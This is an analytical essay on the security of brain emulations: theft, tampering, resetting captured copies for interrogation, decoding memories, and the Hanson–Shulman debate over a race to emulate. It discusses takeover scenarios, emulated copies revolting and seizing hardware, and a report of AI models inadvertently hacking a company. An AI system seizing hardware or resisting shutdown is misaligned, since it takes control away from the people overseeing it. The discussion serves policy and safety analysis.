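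A spy service could also imitate an emulation without access to its file, by training a model on its conversations if it talked to enough people. The imitation would lack any memory that never came up. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of using a similar method, called distillation, to extract capabilities from American models on a large scale by training on the models' answers.

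Whether attackers will keep their advantage is less clear. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks carried out with AI. The month before, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI's models had inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The companies that issued the warning also argued that AI gives defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. Defenders can search their own code first, but they have to repair every system that matters, because an attacker needs only one they missed.

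### Open or secret research?

Eckersley and Sandberg also argued that whether researchers should publish their work on emulation depends on computer security. They thought openness would make the technology safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, but may be more dangerous if insecurity is "deep and unavoidable". They leaned towards the hopeful view and tentatively recommended open science and open-source software.

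Publishing emulation code lets many people look for flaws before anyone's life depends on it. It also makes it harder for one government to gain a decisive lead in secret, since others can build the same thing. These benefits require that defenders can use what they learn. Where they can't fix flaws fast enough, publication shows attackers which flaws to exploit and gives anyone who has stolen a mind the software to run it.

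The evidence since 2014 counts against their optimism where the attacker is a strong state, but secrecy may not stop such a state either. In a report on protecting AI research, RAND found that insights are harder to guard than model weights because they are spread among many people and documents, though RAND thought companies could still reduce the risk a lot. A method for emulating brains would be spread in the same way. Secrecy would probably keep it from small groups for longer than from a major intelligence service, but small groups could not afford the chips anyway.

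The best policy is probably for researchers to publish the program that runs emulations, along with its security design, but guard every scan and saved state as closely as possible. Publishing the program is less dangerous because a thief who has no scan or saved state has nobody to run on it.

### Agents and impostors

An intelligence service could train one agent for ten years and then start a copy for every target. Without bodies, the copies would work online, posing as recruiters, journalists or lonely strangers. Each would know whatever the agent knew when the service saved the file, so catching one could expose the methods of all the others. The service could limit the damage by saving the agent before any briefing and telling each copy only about its own target.

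AI could do most of this work too, so emulation would be useful mainly when the target already knows a particular person. Suppose a dissident has exchanged letters with an exiled colonel for years. An AI imitation of the colonel might fail if the dissident mentioned a night that neither had written about. A stolen copy of the colonel would remember the night, but the thieves would first have to persuade or trick it into helping.

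Cryptography is the usual defence against impostors. Each person holds a private key, a secret number that lets them sign messages with a signature others can check but not forge. If an emulation stored its key in the same file as its mind, a thief who copied the file would get both, and the stolen copy could then sign as the original.

### Tampering and assassination

Replacing an official's saved state with an altered one could do more damage than stealing it. In a June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) puts malicious changes to an AI model's weights in the same category of critical incident as theft. Nobody knows how to edit a particular belief in a brain model, but an attacker could instead run a stolen copy, win it over with arguments, threats or false news, then save it and put it in place of the original. The returned official would remember all this and have to hide it from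 colleagues, much as a living double agent does.

A simpler attack would be to restore an older version of the official. Suppose a counter-intelligence officer begins to suspect a colleague on Tuesday. If an accomplice reports a hardware fault and restarts the officer from Monday's saved state, the officer will no longer have that suspicion. A check for tampering would find nothing wrong, because the file is genuine. The officer would know that a day was missing but not what had happened in it.

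Malicious software could also kill an emulation. One without backups would be as easy to erase as any other file, and the loss might look like an equipment failure. One with backups would lose only the time since the last good one, so a competent assassin would attack the backups first, as ransomware attackers already do. An assassin could also corrupt each new saved state for a year before striking, which would force the owner to restore one from a year earlier. To detect this, the owner would have to occasionally restart saved states and talk to them, which would cost about $40,000 an hour.

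Slow damage might be hardest to recognise. A government would notice if an emulated minister were erased, but a small error in the emulation's rules for learning could leave the minister forgetful or reckless, and colleagues might put the change down to overwork.

### Locking up a stored mind

Isolation is the surest defence. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings that would protect AI models at level 5. They would have little connection to the outside, run fixed software and admit few people. Engineers would divide the system into sealed parts, join some of them with data diodes (links that physically carry data in only one direction) and prove mathematically that the most important components behave as designed. RAND thinks such centres could be built with existing technology, though it still recommends prototypes.

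A state could accept those limits for a vault of saved officers. An emulated commander could also work under them if reports came in through one narrow channel and orders went out through another. But civilians in an emulated city would want to talk to relatives, shop and trade with the rest of the world, which would be hard to do through a data diode. They would therefore be the most exposed, despite being the least able to defend themselves.

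Backups make a mind harder to destroy but easier to steal, because each copy is another target for a thief. Splitting the file can help protect against both theft and destruction. In the simplest version, technicians generate a random file as long as the mind, combine the two number by number, and store the random file at one site and the result at another, so that either file alone is just noise. More elaborate methods produce five shares, any three of which can rebuild the mind. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into each site, independently of the others, and can both read and destroy whatever is there.

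| Arrangement | Chance of theft | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|
| One complete copy | 10% | 10% |
| Five complete copies at five sites | 41% | 0.001% |
| Five shares, all needed | 0.001% | 41% |
| Five shares, any three needed | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Each share is as large as the original, so five would take up 17.5 petabytes, a small expense next to the cost of running the mind. The calculation is too favourable if all five sites use the same software, because one flaw could then give a thief access to all of them. Splitting also protects a mind only while it is stored. To run it, technicians have to bring the shares together in one place, which makes that place a better target for a thief.

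Checks for tampering have a similar limit. For a saved state, technicians can compute a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. They can also number the states and have a separate device sign each number, to stop an attacker from substituting an older state. A running emulation has no fixed fingerprint because it changes constantly as it thinks. Technicians could record everything it sees and hears, repeat the run on other machines from the last trusted state, and compare the results. That would double the computing required, and it would not reveal a lie told to the emulation, since both runs would contain it.

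### Encrypting a mind while it runs

Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk, but the computer has to decrypt the file to run it. Paul Christiano's *secure homes for digital people* describes a way to protect someone whose code a captor already has. Obfuscation, a form of encryption for working programs, would scramble the person together with a simulated home, so that the captor could run the code but not read or usefully change it. Inside the home, the person would control what they saw and felt, and could ignore the captor or pause.

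Christiano estimates the present slowdown at around ten billion times, so one second of thought would take more than 300 years. He thinks research might eventually reduce it to a factor of two, but that a factor of 10 or 10,000 is also quite plausible. The captor could get in through a bug in the home or a persuasive enough conversation. A comment under the post describes it as meant to be a "fun cryptography problem".

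Obfuscation alone would not stop a captor from resetting the person. In Christiano's example, a captor who could restart the same saved state might try a billion approaches until one worked. At the central hardware estimate, a billion one-minute attempts would cost about $670 billion even without obfuscation, but a thousand would cost only $670,000. Christiano proposes a small tamper-proof device that signs each new input with a number and never signs two inputs with the same number. The person's code would not run without a fresh signature, so the captor could not go back and try again.

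As a commenter pointed out, the rule that stops a thief from restarting an old state also stops the owner, which is a serious drawback. To recover a lost person from a backup, rescuers would have to replay every input the person had received since the backup was made, in the same order, and a captor is unlikely to have kept those records. The scheme also can't prevent a captor from deleting the person. Armies would dislike the scheme too, because most military uses of emulation depend on copying and resetting people freely, and an officer whose code prevented both would be little more useful to them than a living one.

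### Copies that read a secret and vanish

Resetting could also help to keep secrets. A ministry could copy a trusted adviser each time it needed a file read, then delete the copy once it had reported its conclusion, as Robin Hanson would do with his police copy. The copy would exist for perhaps an hour, so it could not reveal the secret years later, as a living adviser might.

The answer can leak information, so the ministry would have to keep it short. If the copy may choose only among eight ratings, each answer carries three bits. A thousand answers could still carry 3,000 bits, enough for a disloyal adviser to encode the names and addresses of several agents. Technicians would also have to erase the working memory, the logs and any automatic backup.

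Stealing the adviser's saved state would weaken the method even if every copy were deleted on schedule. Suppose an adviser reads a secret estimate of the size of an enemy's submarine fleet and concludes that a blockade would fail. A thief who learned the conclusion could show the stolen adviser various invented estimates and see which ones led to the same conclusion. This would not reveal the exact number, but it might narrow the range a good deal.

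### Stolen now, opened later

All these defences rely on cryptography somewhere, and cryptography can suddenly turn out to have had weaknesses all along. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased AI models. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Both now plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

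Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to hurry. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that adversaries were "already collecting encrypted information" to read once they could. It also quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who advised people after a briefing to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Computers have mostly used these two families of methods to agree on secret keys and to sign files.

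For a stored mind, the two functions carry different risks. An enemy who recorded an emulation on its way to a backup site and later broke the key-agreement method would have the whole person. If the enemy broke the signatures instead, an altered emulation of an official could pass every check. A file that never left its vault would be safer, because disk encryption normally uses another kind of cipher, usually AES. Researchers have found no practical attack on full AES, although Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on a reduced version.

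Newer methods can fail too. The same work significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, before anyone depended on it. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that the test of readiness is how quickly an organisation can replace one algorithm with another. That is good advice for protecting future files, but a new algorithm can't protect a copy the enemy already has.

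Most stolen secrets lose value over time. Governments change passwords, redraw war plans and scrap ships, so a file that takes 20 years to decrypt may be of only historical interest. A stolen mind could stay useful for longer, because a person can't change in the same way. Suppose an enemy records a 35-year-old colonel's encrypted saved state in 2050 and decrypts it in 2070, when the colonel's emulation is chief of staff. The codes in the file are useless by then, but the colonel's temper, habits of judgement and private loyalties may have changed little, so the enemy could test a deception on the younger version before trying it on the chief of staff. The enemy could also question the copy about informants the colonel had met, who might still be alive, and about matters that nobody thought secret in 2050. Cheaper chips would make all this more affordable in 2070 than in 2050.

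The person in the stolen file would also wake up in enemy hands, perhaps decades after everyone who might have negotiated their release had stopped looking. Unlike a stolen document, the copy could suffer, and neither a later apology nor changing the encryption keys would bring it back under anyone's protection.

A state that expected its ciphers to fail within a person's lifetime could still protect stored minds by splitting each one into shares kept at separate sites. If the shares are made with truly random numbers, one share contains no information about the person, so no advance in mathematics or computing could decode a single share. Couriers would have to carry the shares, because an enemy could record enough of them from a network, wait for the network's encryption to fail and reconstruct the person.

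## Could a captured copy be made to give up what the person knows?

Someone who stole an emulated officer's saved state could run it and question the emulated officer, or leave it off and try to read the memories from the stored map of the brain's connections. Questioning would require a working emulation and the chips to run it. Neither is needed to read memories from a sufficiently detailed map, so in principle that method could work on a dead person whom nobody had emulated. But it would require a better understanding of how brains record memories than any neuroscientist has.

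### Questioning with resets

A living prisoner learns from an interrogator's questions what the captors know and what they still want. If the interrogator restarts a copy from the same saved state for each session, the copy remembers none of the earlier questions, but the interrogator still has notes from those sessions.

A government could afford many sessions, since a copy without long-term learning needs only about 21,000 chips, which cost roughly $40,000 an hour. Suppose, for illustration, that each one-hour session has an independent 1% chance of success. As with the coup plotter's rehearsals, 300 attempts would then give a 95% chance of at least one success, at a cost of $12 million. Run one after another on the same chips, they would take twelve and a half days.

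The captor would also control everything the copy saw and heard, and could hide the capture from it. The copy might wake in what looked like its own headquarters. A familiar colleague would tell it that it had lost a day to a hardware fault, then ask it to go through its list of informants. An AI could play the colleague. Early attempts would probably fail over a small mistake, such as using a nickname that nobody in the office used any more, but the captor would learn from the copy's suspicion what to correct before the next attempt.

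The officer's side could agree on a code word with the officer in advance and tell the officer to trust nobody who didn't know it. A short code word would be useless, because the captor could reset the copy after each wrong guess. If the word came from a list of 10,000, trying them all in one-minute sessions would cost less than $7 million. Four random words from the same list would have 10 quadrillion possible combinations, far too many to try, though the captor might still trick the copy into saying them.

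Resets would also help with friendly questioning. Hanns Scharff, who questioned captured Allied airmen for the German air force in the Second World War, chatted with them as if he already knew everything, so they saw no harm in supplying a missing detail. If a copy let a detail slip, an interrogator could reset the copy and use that detail in the next session, seeming to know more each time.

### When more attempts stop helping

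The 95% figure assumes that each session has an independent 1% chance of success. The 1% might instead reflect the captor's uncertainty about the officer. Perhaps one officer in ten has a 10% chance of talking in each session, and the other nine would never talk. Or perhaps one in 100 would talk in the first session and the rest never would. A single session has a 1% chance of success in both cases, but repeated sessions could raise the chance to almost 10% in the first case and would not raise it at all in the second.

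| Reason for the 1% | After 1 session | After 30 sessions | After 300 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance events in each session | 1% | 26% | 95% |
| One officer in ten might talk | 1% | 9.6% | 10% |
| One officer in 100 talks at once | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If one officer in ten might talk, nearly all the benefit comes from the first 30 sessions, which cost $1.2 million. After 30 failed sessions, the chance that a given officer might talk has fallen from 10% to about 0.5%, and the captor would do better to spend any further money on another prisoner.

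An interrogator who keeps restarting the copy from the same saved state gains least by repeating the same approach. If the program runs without random noise, the same words at the same moments produce exactly the same conversation. New approaches help, and so does experience. An interrogator who corrects a staged scene after each failure should do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. Deception should gain the most from repetition, because it can work on an officer who stays loyal and might resist every threat and bribe.

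### Sorting true answers from false ones

Research on living prisoners suggests that coercion gets people to answer more readily than it gets them to tell the truth. The US Senate's intelligence committee reviewed CIA records on prisoners the agency held after 2001. It concluded in 2014 that harsh methods had not been an effective way to get intelligence and that several prisoners subjected to them had made things up. The CIA replied that some had given useful information, though it could not say whether gentler methods would have produced the same information.

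Severe stress also damages memory. In 2004 Charles Morgan and colleagues reported a test of more than 500 people at US military survival schools, each of whom went through one interrogation with physical confrontation and one without. In live line-ups a day after their release, about 62% correctly identified the calm interrogator, but about 30% identified the violent one.

A captor who could reset the copy could start each session with it rested, but would still have to tell true answers from false ones. Suppose that 1% of 300 sessions produce an informant's real name and 20% produce an invented one. The captor then has about three true answers among 63. If the copies chose the invented names at random from a list of a thousand, only one or two false names would come up twice, so the real name, which would come up about three times, would probably stand out.

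But copies of one person would often invent the same lies. Under pressure, many would name the same former neighbour or schoolteacher, and every copy of an officer who had prepared a false name before capture would give that name. Agreement among copies is therefore much weaker evidence of truth than agreement among living prisoners who have had no chance to confer.

Flaws in the emulation could also make different copies give the same false answer. Some patients with brain damage confabulate, filling gaps in their memory with false details that they sincerely believe. An emulation with missing or altered synapses might do the same, and every copy would have the same flaws. No test for lying would catch these errors. The captor could estimate the copy's reliability by asking about things that other sources had already confirmed. If it got 190 out of 200 right, its other answers might be about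 95% reliable, but a name the officer heard once would probably be less reliable than facts the officer had used for years.

Passwords suit a captor best because the captor can test them. Suppose the copy recalls each character of a 20-character password correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. It would get the whole password right 36% of the time. But there are 1,880 ways to change one character, so a captor with unlimited tries could correct any single mistake, which raises the chance to about 74%. The captor has no similar way to test what the copy says about a minister's private intention to make concessions in a border dispute.

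### Reading memories from the wiring

If captors could read a copy's memories without running it, lies and staged scenes would no longer matter. Neuroscientists disagree about whether this is possible even in principle. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 of them, including 33 specialists in how the brain stores memories. The researchers asked whether scientists with ideal techniques could read at least one specific memory, such as a password or the route through a maze, from a snapshot of a whole brain, including its molecules. Of those who answered, 45.6% agreed and 32.1% disagreed.

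The respondents also estimated the chance that a brain preserved by the best existing method under ideal conditions would keep enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median estimate was 41%, but the answers fell into two clusters, around 10% and 75%. The median was 30% among memory specialists and 50% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

These figures probably lean towards optimism. Only 12% of the specialists and 7% of the others replied to the invitation, and people who find the idea plausible may have been more likely to reply. One of the three authors works for a foundation that promotes preserving people after death. The question also counted any long-term memory, whereas an intelligence service would want a particular one. When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked what else might be needed to read out a memory, 43% of respondents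 chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states. A captor would have little such information about a secretive officer.

Experiments are much further behind. A $100,000 prize for decoding a "non-trivial" memory from a static map of connections was still on offer in December 2025, when Brain Inspired released a panel discussion about it, *BI 227 Decoding Memories* (2025). One panellist guessed that scientists would struggle to read any memory even from a complete mouse connectome. Imaging adds errors, and brains differ for reasons unrelated to learning, so anyone decoding a memory has to know which differences reflect learning.

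Several panellists thought the zebra finch, a songbird that learns its song when young, would be a good place to start. One said it would be interesting just to learn from a bird's wiring that its song had four syllables and how long each lasted. *Circuits of Birdsong*, a page by a Max Planck Institute laboratory that maps these circuits, says scientists do not clearly understand how wiring encodes even the simplest learned behaviour. A four-syllable song contains far less information than a conversation, and the researchers know in advance which part of the brain to search.

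*Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus* (2025) shows how hard it may be to find the content of a memory. The team labelled cells that were active while mice learned an association, then reconstructed their connections with electron microscopy. The cells showed no strong preference for connecting to one another, so searching for groups of interconnected cells would probably not reveal a memory. Instead, they had expanded their connections through output terminals that each contact several other cells. With enough work, someone examining a brain might use these changes to tell that a mouse had learned something, but the changes do not show what it learned.

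Human memories would be even harder to read. No two people store them alike, so a dictionary matching one officer's neural activity to its meaning would not work for another. The obvious way to build a dictionary for a particular officer is to run the emulation, show it words and faces, and record which neurons respond.

### Watching the mind while it runs

A captor could question the copy while reading its brain activity, much as researchers already do with living people. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, worked with four people who had lost most or all of their speech and had electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement. Three of them silently imagined sentences that the researchers gave them, and a computer decoded the words from their brain activity. With a vocabulary of 50 words,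 it got 14% to 33% of the words wrong. Two of them also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and it got 26% to 54% wrong.

Some inner speech could be decoded even when participants hadn't been told to use it. When two participants counted coloured shapes, the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted. But when the researchers asked people to think about something like a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish.

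Decoders can also describe what people see. In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) trained a decoder on brain scans of six people watching short videos, then used it to write descriptions of new ones. The descriptions were accurate enough to identify the right video out of 100 about half the time, compared with 1% by chance. The method also worked when people only recalled the videos. Horikawa averaged five repetitions of each test item to get cleaner signals.

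Ienca (2026) points out in *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy* that all brain decoders infer the most likely content with a model trained on many examples. An unwilling person can spoil the test or refuse to provide the examples. *Identifying Criteria for the Evaluation of the Implications of Brain Reading* reports that small muscle movements or thinking about something else can ruin a scan. In *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, Sankaran and Chiong (2026) distinguish devices that decode what a person intends to communicate from those that decode language without that intent. An interrogator would need the second kind, since a prisoner who refuses to answer isn't trying to communicate.

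An emulation would remove several of these obstacles. The captor could record every neuron, whereas electrodes reach only a few hundred and scanners give blurred averages. Muscle movements would add no noise. A hundred hours of training examples would cost about $4 million, and the copy might supply them without suspecting anything, by watching films in what it took for its own living room. The captor could then reset the copy and ask without warning for the informant's name. The name might come to mind before the copy could think of something else, so refusing to speak would protect it much less than it protects a living prisoner.

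Decoding a running copy's thoughts is conjectural, but it would need fewer new discoveries than reading memories from a static brain map. The decoder would have to recognise only what the copy was thinking about at the time, and laboratories can already do a crude version of that. Confabulation would remain a problem, because a false memory that the copy believed would look much like a true one.

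### Who would be worth capturing?

The value of a secret depends on how long it lasts and whether a captor can check it. The lifetimes in the table are rough judgements.

| Target | Secret | Useful for | How a captor could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder of codes | Current passwords or launch codes | Hours to months | Try it, unless wrong guesses lock the system |
| Head of government | Private limits in a negotiation | Weeks to years | Only by testing them in a crisis |
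| Intelligence officer | Names of informants | Years to decades | Watch the people named |
| Weapons designer | Known faults and failed designs | Decades | Repeat the tests |

Codes are a poor target because a government could change them all before a captor woke the copy. Copying a detailed emulation over a fast link takes about a month, and imaging a brain from scratch might take ten years. The risk is greater if the captor seizes a running data centre. A weapons designer's knowledge stays useful much longer. A fault in a warhead matters for as long as the warhead is in service, and a list of failed designs could save a rival years of tests.

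Spies already have a partial substitute for a captured copy of a foreign leader. The CIA has built a chatbot that lets its analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, according to *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. The article gives no figures on how often the virtual leaders are right. A stolen copy of a president would remember a private promise that nobody recorded, which the chatbot cannot reveal. But the copy would know nothing that happened after it was saved, while analysts can update a chatbot every day, so the chatbot is probably better for predicting next week's speech.

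A captor might also look for secrets in the brains of the dead. Preservation organisations report having preserved several hundred people, with thousands more signed up (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026, *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*). Stealing a retired engineer's brain from a private storage tank would be easier than stealing documents from a weapons laboratory.

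A captured copy might lack the person's memories if the brain was poorly preserved. Preserving Hope's *The Brain Preservation Foundation* recounts that Aurelia Song and Greg Fahy won a prize in 2018 for preserving the connectome of a large mammal, but they worked under laboratory conditions. With human patients, technicians have to wait until the heart has stopped and a doctor has declared death, and by then clots may be keeping preservative chemicals out of parts of the brain. A government prepared to break the law could start earlier, so a brain taken from a living prisoner might be better preserved than a willing customer's.

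In the 2026 survey, 334 American physicians considered a preservation that began within minutes and left the brain's structure intact. Their median estimate of the chance that enough memory and personality would remain to make revival possible some day was 25.5%. That is lower than the neuroscientists' figure, but the physicians answered a more demanding question, and few of them study how the brain stores memory.

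A captured copy would probably lack the last things the person learned. *Structural brain preservation* argues that long-term memories survive in the brain's structure, since patients keep them through operations in which surgeons cool the brain until its electrical activity stops. Short-term memory is more likely to depend on activity that preservation would end. A copy of an officer might therefore remember a code the officer had used for a year but not one read a minute before death.

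A stolen preserved brain would lose most of its value to the thief before it could be emulated. The neuroscientists' median forecast for the first human emulation was 2125, with a 10% chance by about 2075. If an intelligence officer died in 2030, nearly every informant the officer knew would be dead by 2125. Weapons knowledge stays useful longer, and the United States still keeps some details of its 1940s nuclear bombs secret, but AI may have rediscovered most of that knowledge by then. Preserved brains are therefore a minor target for now. A government that worries about them could bar a few hundred weapons designers and senior intelligence officers from having their brains preserved, or store the brains itself.

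### What the captor would be doing to the copy

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposed a principle of analogy for how people should treat virtual animals. He told Gizmodo that it may be best to assume an emulation could have the same mental processes as the original. Applied to human emulations, the principle implies that an interrogator who would not torture a person should not torture that person's copy either.

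Interrogators would have a hard time denying that the copy might suffer, because their work depends on it remembering what the officer remembers and giving in when the officer would. The more accurate the copy is, the harder it is to argue that it only appears to suffer. Even someone who thought there was only a 10% chance that the copy was conscious should be troubled by torturing it for 300 hours. Under the usual approach of weighting harm by its probability, that would be as bad as torturing someone who was certainly conscious for 30 hours.

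Resetting a copy removes its memory of pain only after it has felt the pain, so a reset does not undo the harm, though a captor might argue that it does. A surgeon who gave patients a drug that blocked memory but not pain would do them a terrible wrong, even if they all went home content. Sandberg told Live Science, for *Uploading the Mind*, that emulations could have "partial deaths", losing only the memories since the last backup, and that these do not seem as bad as ordinary death. But he was imagining an emulation that took a risk and came back, and he also counted suffering among the things that make death bad.

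Resetting the copy would also let captors do more harm. What they can do to a living prisoner is limited because the prisoner eventually collapses or dies, but a copy restored from a saved state would be as fresh for the three-hundredth session as for the first. The copy would have no injuries for a doctor to find, and the captor could delete it along with the records.

People who defend torture usually appeal to an emergency, such as a bomb that will go off within hours. Three hundred sessions in a row take nearly two weeks. To fit them into one hour, the captor would need 6.3 million chips, almost a sixth of the world's present stock. Resets are much more useful to a captor with plenty of time, who can also try other sources.

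Deceiving a copy would be less cruel than threatening it. A copy that spent its hour chatting pleasantly with someone posing as a colleague might never feel afraid, although the captor would still be using it against its own side and deleting it afterwards. Deception should also gain more from repetition than threats do, which would give a calculating captor a selfish reason to choose it, though an angry captor might still use threats.

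Reading a memory from a map of the brain's wiring, without ever running the emulation, would cause no suffering. Ienca argues that taking what someone meant to keep private can still be wrong, and compares decoding thoughts to reading a private diary, which also takes interpretation. A stolen brain would hold much more than most people put in a diary, including things that friends and lovers told its owner in confidence. Those people might still be alive, and none of them would have agreed to share their secrets with a foreign government.

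## Would these uses drive weapons development and a race to emulate first?

A captured weapons designer can describe only work already done. Copies of a willing designer could do new work, and since at least 2008 writers have worried that this prospect would set states racing to emulate first. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. A state with emulation copies its best scientists into its weapons laboratories.
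2. The copies do many years of research in a short time and produce a decisive weapon.
3. The state uses its lead to disarm everyone else before they catch up.
4. Other states see this coming, so all of them hurry and skip precautions that would slow them down.

The fourth step requires only that governments believe the first three. They could race for a weapon that nobody was able to build.

### Shulman's case

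Hanson's blog post *Emulations Go Foom* (2008) describes companies competing to sell emulated workers. Carl Shulman replied in the comments and in his own post, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*. He argued that once an emulated engineer costs less to run than a living one costs to employ, the project that made the emulation no longer needs to hire. It can copy its own engineers, who already know the system, and have the copies make emulation cheaper. Each improvement lets the same computers run more engineers.

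Shulman put this into three quantities. The stock of knowledge, *s*, is the number of researcher-years that people and emulations have spent on improving the design. The hardware, *h*, is the amount of computing power the project has. The efficiency, *e*, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it depends on *s*. Knowledge then grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e(s).

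Whether the loop leads to runaway growth depends on how efficiency (*e*) responds to knowledge (*s*). If efficiency doubles whenever knowledge doubles, knowledge keeps doubling at a steady interval, and ten times the hardware cuts that interval to a tenth. If efficiency rises only with the square root of knowledge, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth because there is no emulation yet to improve.

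Shulman expected that a government could give the project a large share of the country's data centres and run many millions of copies at once. At present prices, the number would probably be lower. At $2 per chip per hour, an emulation that costs as much as a $200-an-hour professional would use 100 chips, so 10 million chips would run 100,000 copies. That would still be about twenty times the number of people who now work on emulation and related fields. But engineers would first have to reduce the number of chips needed per mind from the central estimate of 20,000 to 100.

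In the comments, Shulman described what a government might do next. In his scenario, a country that controls much of the world's computing power develops emulation in a secret programme like the Manhattan Project. It scans only skilled people of proven loyalty. Some copies take over military robots and watch the population, while others improve emulation itself at a thousand or a million times human speed. After billions of person-years of work, the copies build new industry within days and extend the state's control to the rest of the world.

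Those speeds are far above the fivefold ceiling for present hardware. Ten million chips could run 500 copies, and even at that ceiling the copies would need 400,000 years to do a billion person-years of work. Compressing each emulation a thousandfold would cut that to 400 years. The scenario needs much better hardware or a much simpler way to run a mind, and probably both.

Shulman's argument about politics was more convincing. He doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it in private hands. The economist James Miller, in a post called *Billion Dollar Bots*, imagined the two countries' armed forces in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would prefer that both sides slow down and take care, but each would gain by taking risks, whatever the other did.

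### Hanson's answers

Hanson thought the leading project would rarely be much more than a year ahead. There are probably few ways to emulate a brain, so rivals would already be using similar methods, and news of a success would attract enormous investment. The first team to make an accurate emulation might not be the first to make a cheap one, because lower costs would come from thousands of small improvements. He accepted that a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but he didn't think it could take over the world.

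Shulman replied that armies have often kept secrets for long periods when the people involved supported the cause. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union partly because some of its scientists were communists, and that it kept its secrets from Germany better. A project staffed by copies of a few loyal people might leak less. But it would still have suppliers, technicians and networks, and AI companies' record against state hackers gives little reason to expect a secret to last for years.

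Hanson and Shulman also disagreed about how much cheap emulated engineers would be worth to their owner. Hanson argued that a project using them in-house would give up the money it could have earned by renting them out, so it would be richer than its rivals but no better at research. Shulman answered that a project that kept its method secret would get far more research per dollar than anyone else. Shulman seems right as long as the secret holds, because even rivals with money cannot buy emulated engineers if the only owner refuses to sell.

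Hanson mainly objected to treating emulation as a weapon at all. In *Total Tech Wars*, he argued that it has no special connection with war beyond being a big change from which some people could gain a lot. Competition over any such technology can look like a fight to the death if everyone expects everyone else to treat it as one, and careless talk about races could create that expectation. He added that governments have wasted a lot of money on technological races they thought they had to win. Shulman answered that states able to disarm all others safely will tend to do so, though he did not recommend it. He wanted treaties backed by inspection, so that nobody would have to trust the leader's motives.

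Shulman also argued that Hanson's peaceful economy could lead to revolt or conquest. In *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, he imagined a data centre running millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, who learn that a new programming language has made their skills worthless and that their landlord is about to switch them off. They might revolt and seize the hardware. Shulman argued that if the owners had a reliable way to prevent this, a government could use it to build an obedient force and take over the world.

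Hanson replied that people in poor societies have often accepted early death without living under totalitarian rule. He also suggested milder precautions, such as replacing old copies gradually so that they never all have a reason to revolt at once. Shulman asked him how likely it was that a secret government project with a six-month lead would take control of the world. Hanson did not give a number, but said that checking workers' records and repossessing their hardware would not be nearly enough to create a world dictatorship. That seems correct, because conquering other countries also takes weapons.

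The closest historical case is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Some people wanted to use it, including the mathematician John von Neumann, whom Miller mentions as an advocate of a first strike on the Soviet Union, but the government did not. This is only weak evidence against Shulman, because the United States had about nine bombs in 1946 and about fifty in 1948, too few to disarm the Soviet Union safely. The case mainly shows that a country can invent a weapon four years before its rival and still have too few to use its lead.

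### Thinking, building and testing

The Manhattan Project's spending suggests that thinking may be only a small part of a weapons programme. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs, took about 4% of the money, while the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the uranium and plutonium, took more than 80%. Engineers had the uranium bomb ready except for its uranium by early May 1945, but did not finish the last uranium part until late July. A thousand copies of Robert Oppenheimer that May would not have produced the uranium any sooner, although better ideas in 1942 might have led to better plants.

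Suppose a new weapon takes ten years to develop, with four years spent thinking and six spent making materials, building and testing. Emulated scientists working at five times normal speed would finish the thinking in under ten months, and the weapon would take 6.8 years. Even if they thought infinitely fast, the weapon would still take six years. The table gives the total time for different kinds of work, using guesses for the share that is thinking.

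| Example | Share that is thinking | Thinking 5 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb that needs new plants for its material | 10% | 9.2 years | 9.0 years | 9 years |
| New missile | 40% | 6.8 years | 6.0 years | 6 years |
| Control software for existing drones | 80% | 3.6 years | 2.1 years | 2 years |
| Malicious software | 95% | 2.4 years | 0.6 years | 0.5 years |

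Adding copies may not speed up the thinking as much as assumed in the table. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a post about AI research, Anders Sandberg doubted that 10,000 people working for a year could beat 1,000 people working for ten years. Some discoveries have to come in order, and researchers have to see one experiment's results before they can plan the next.

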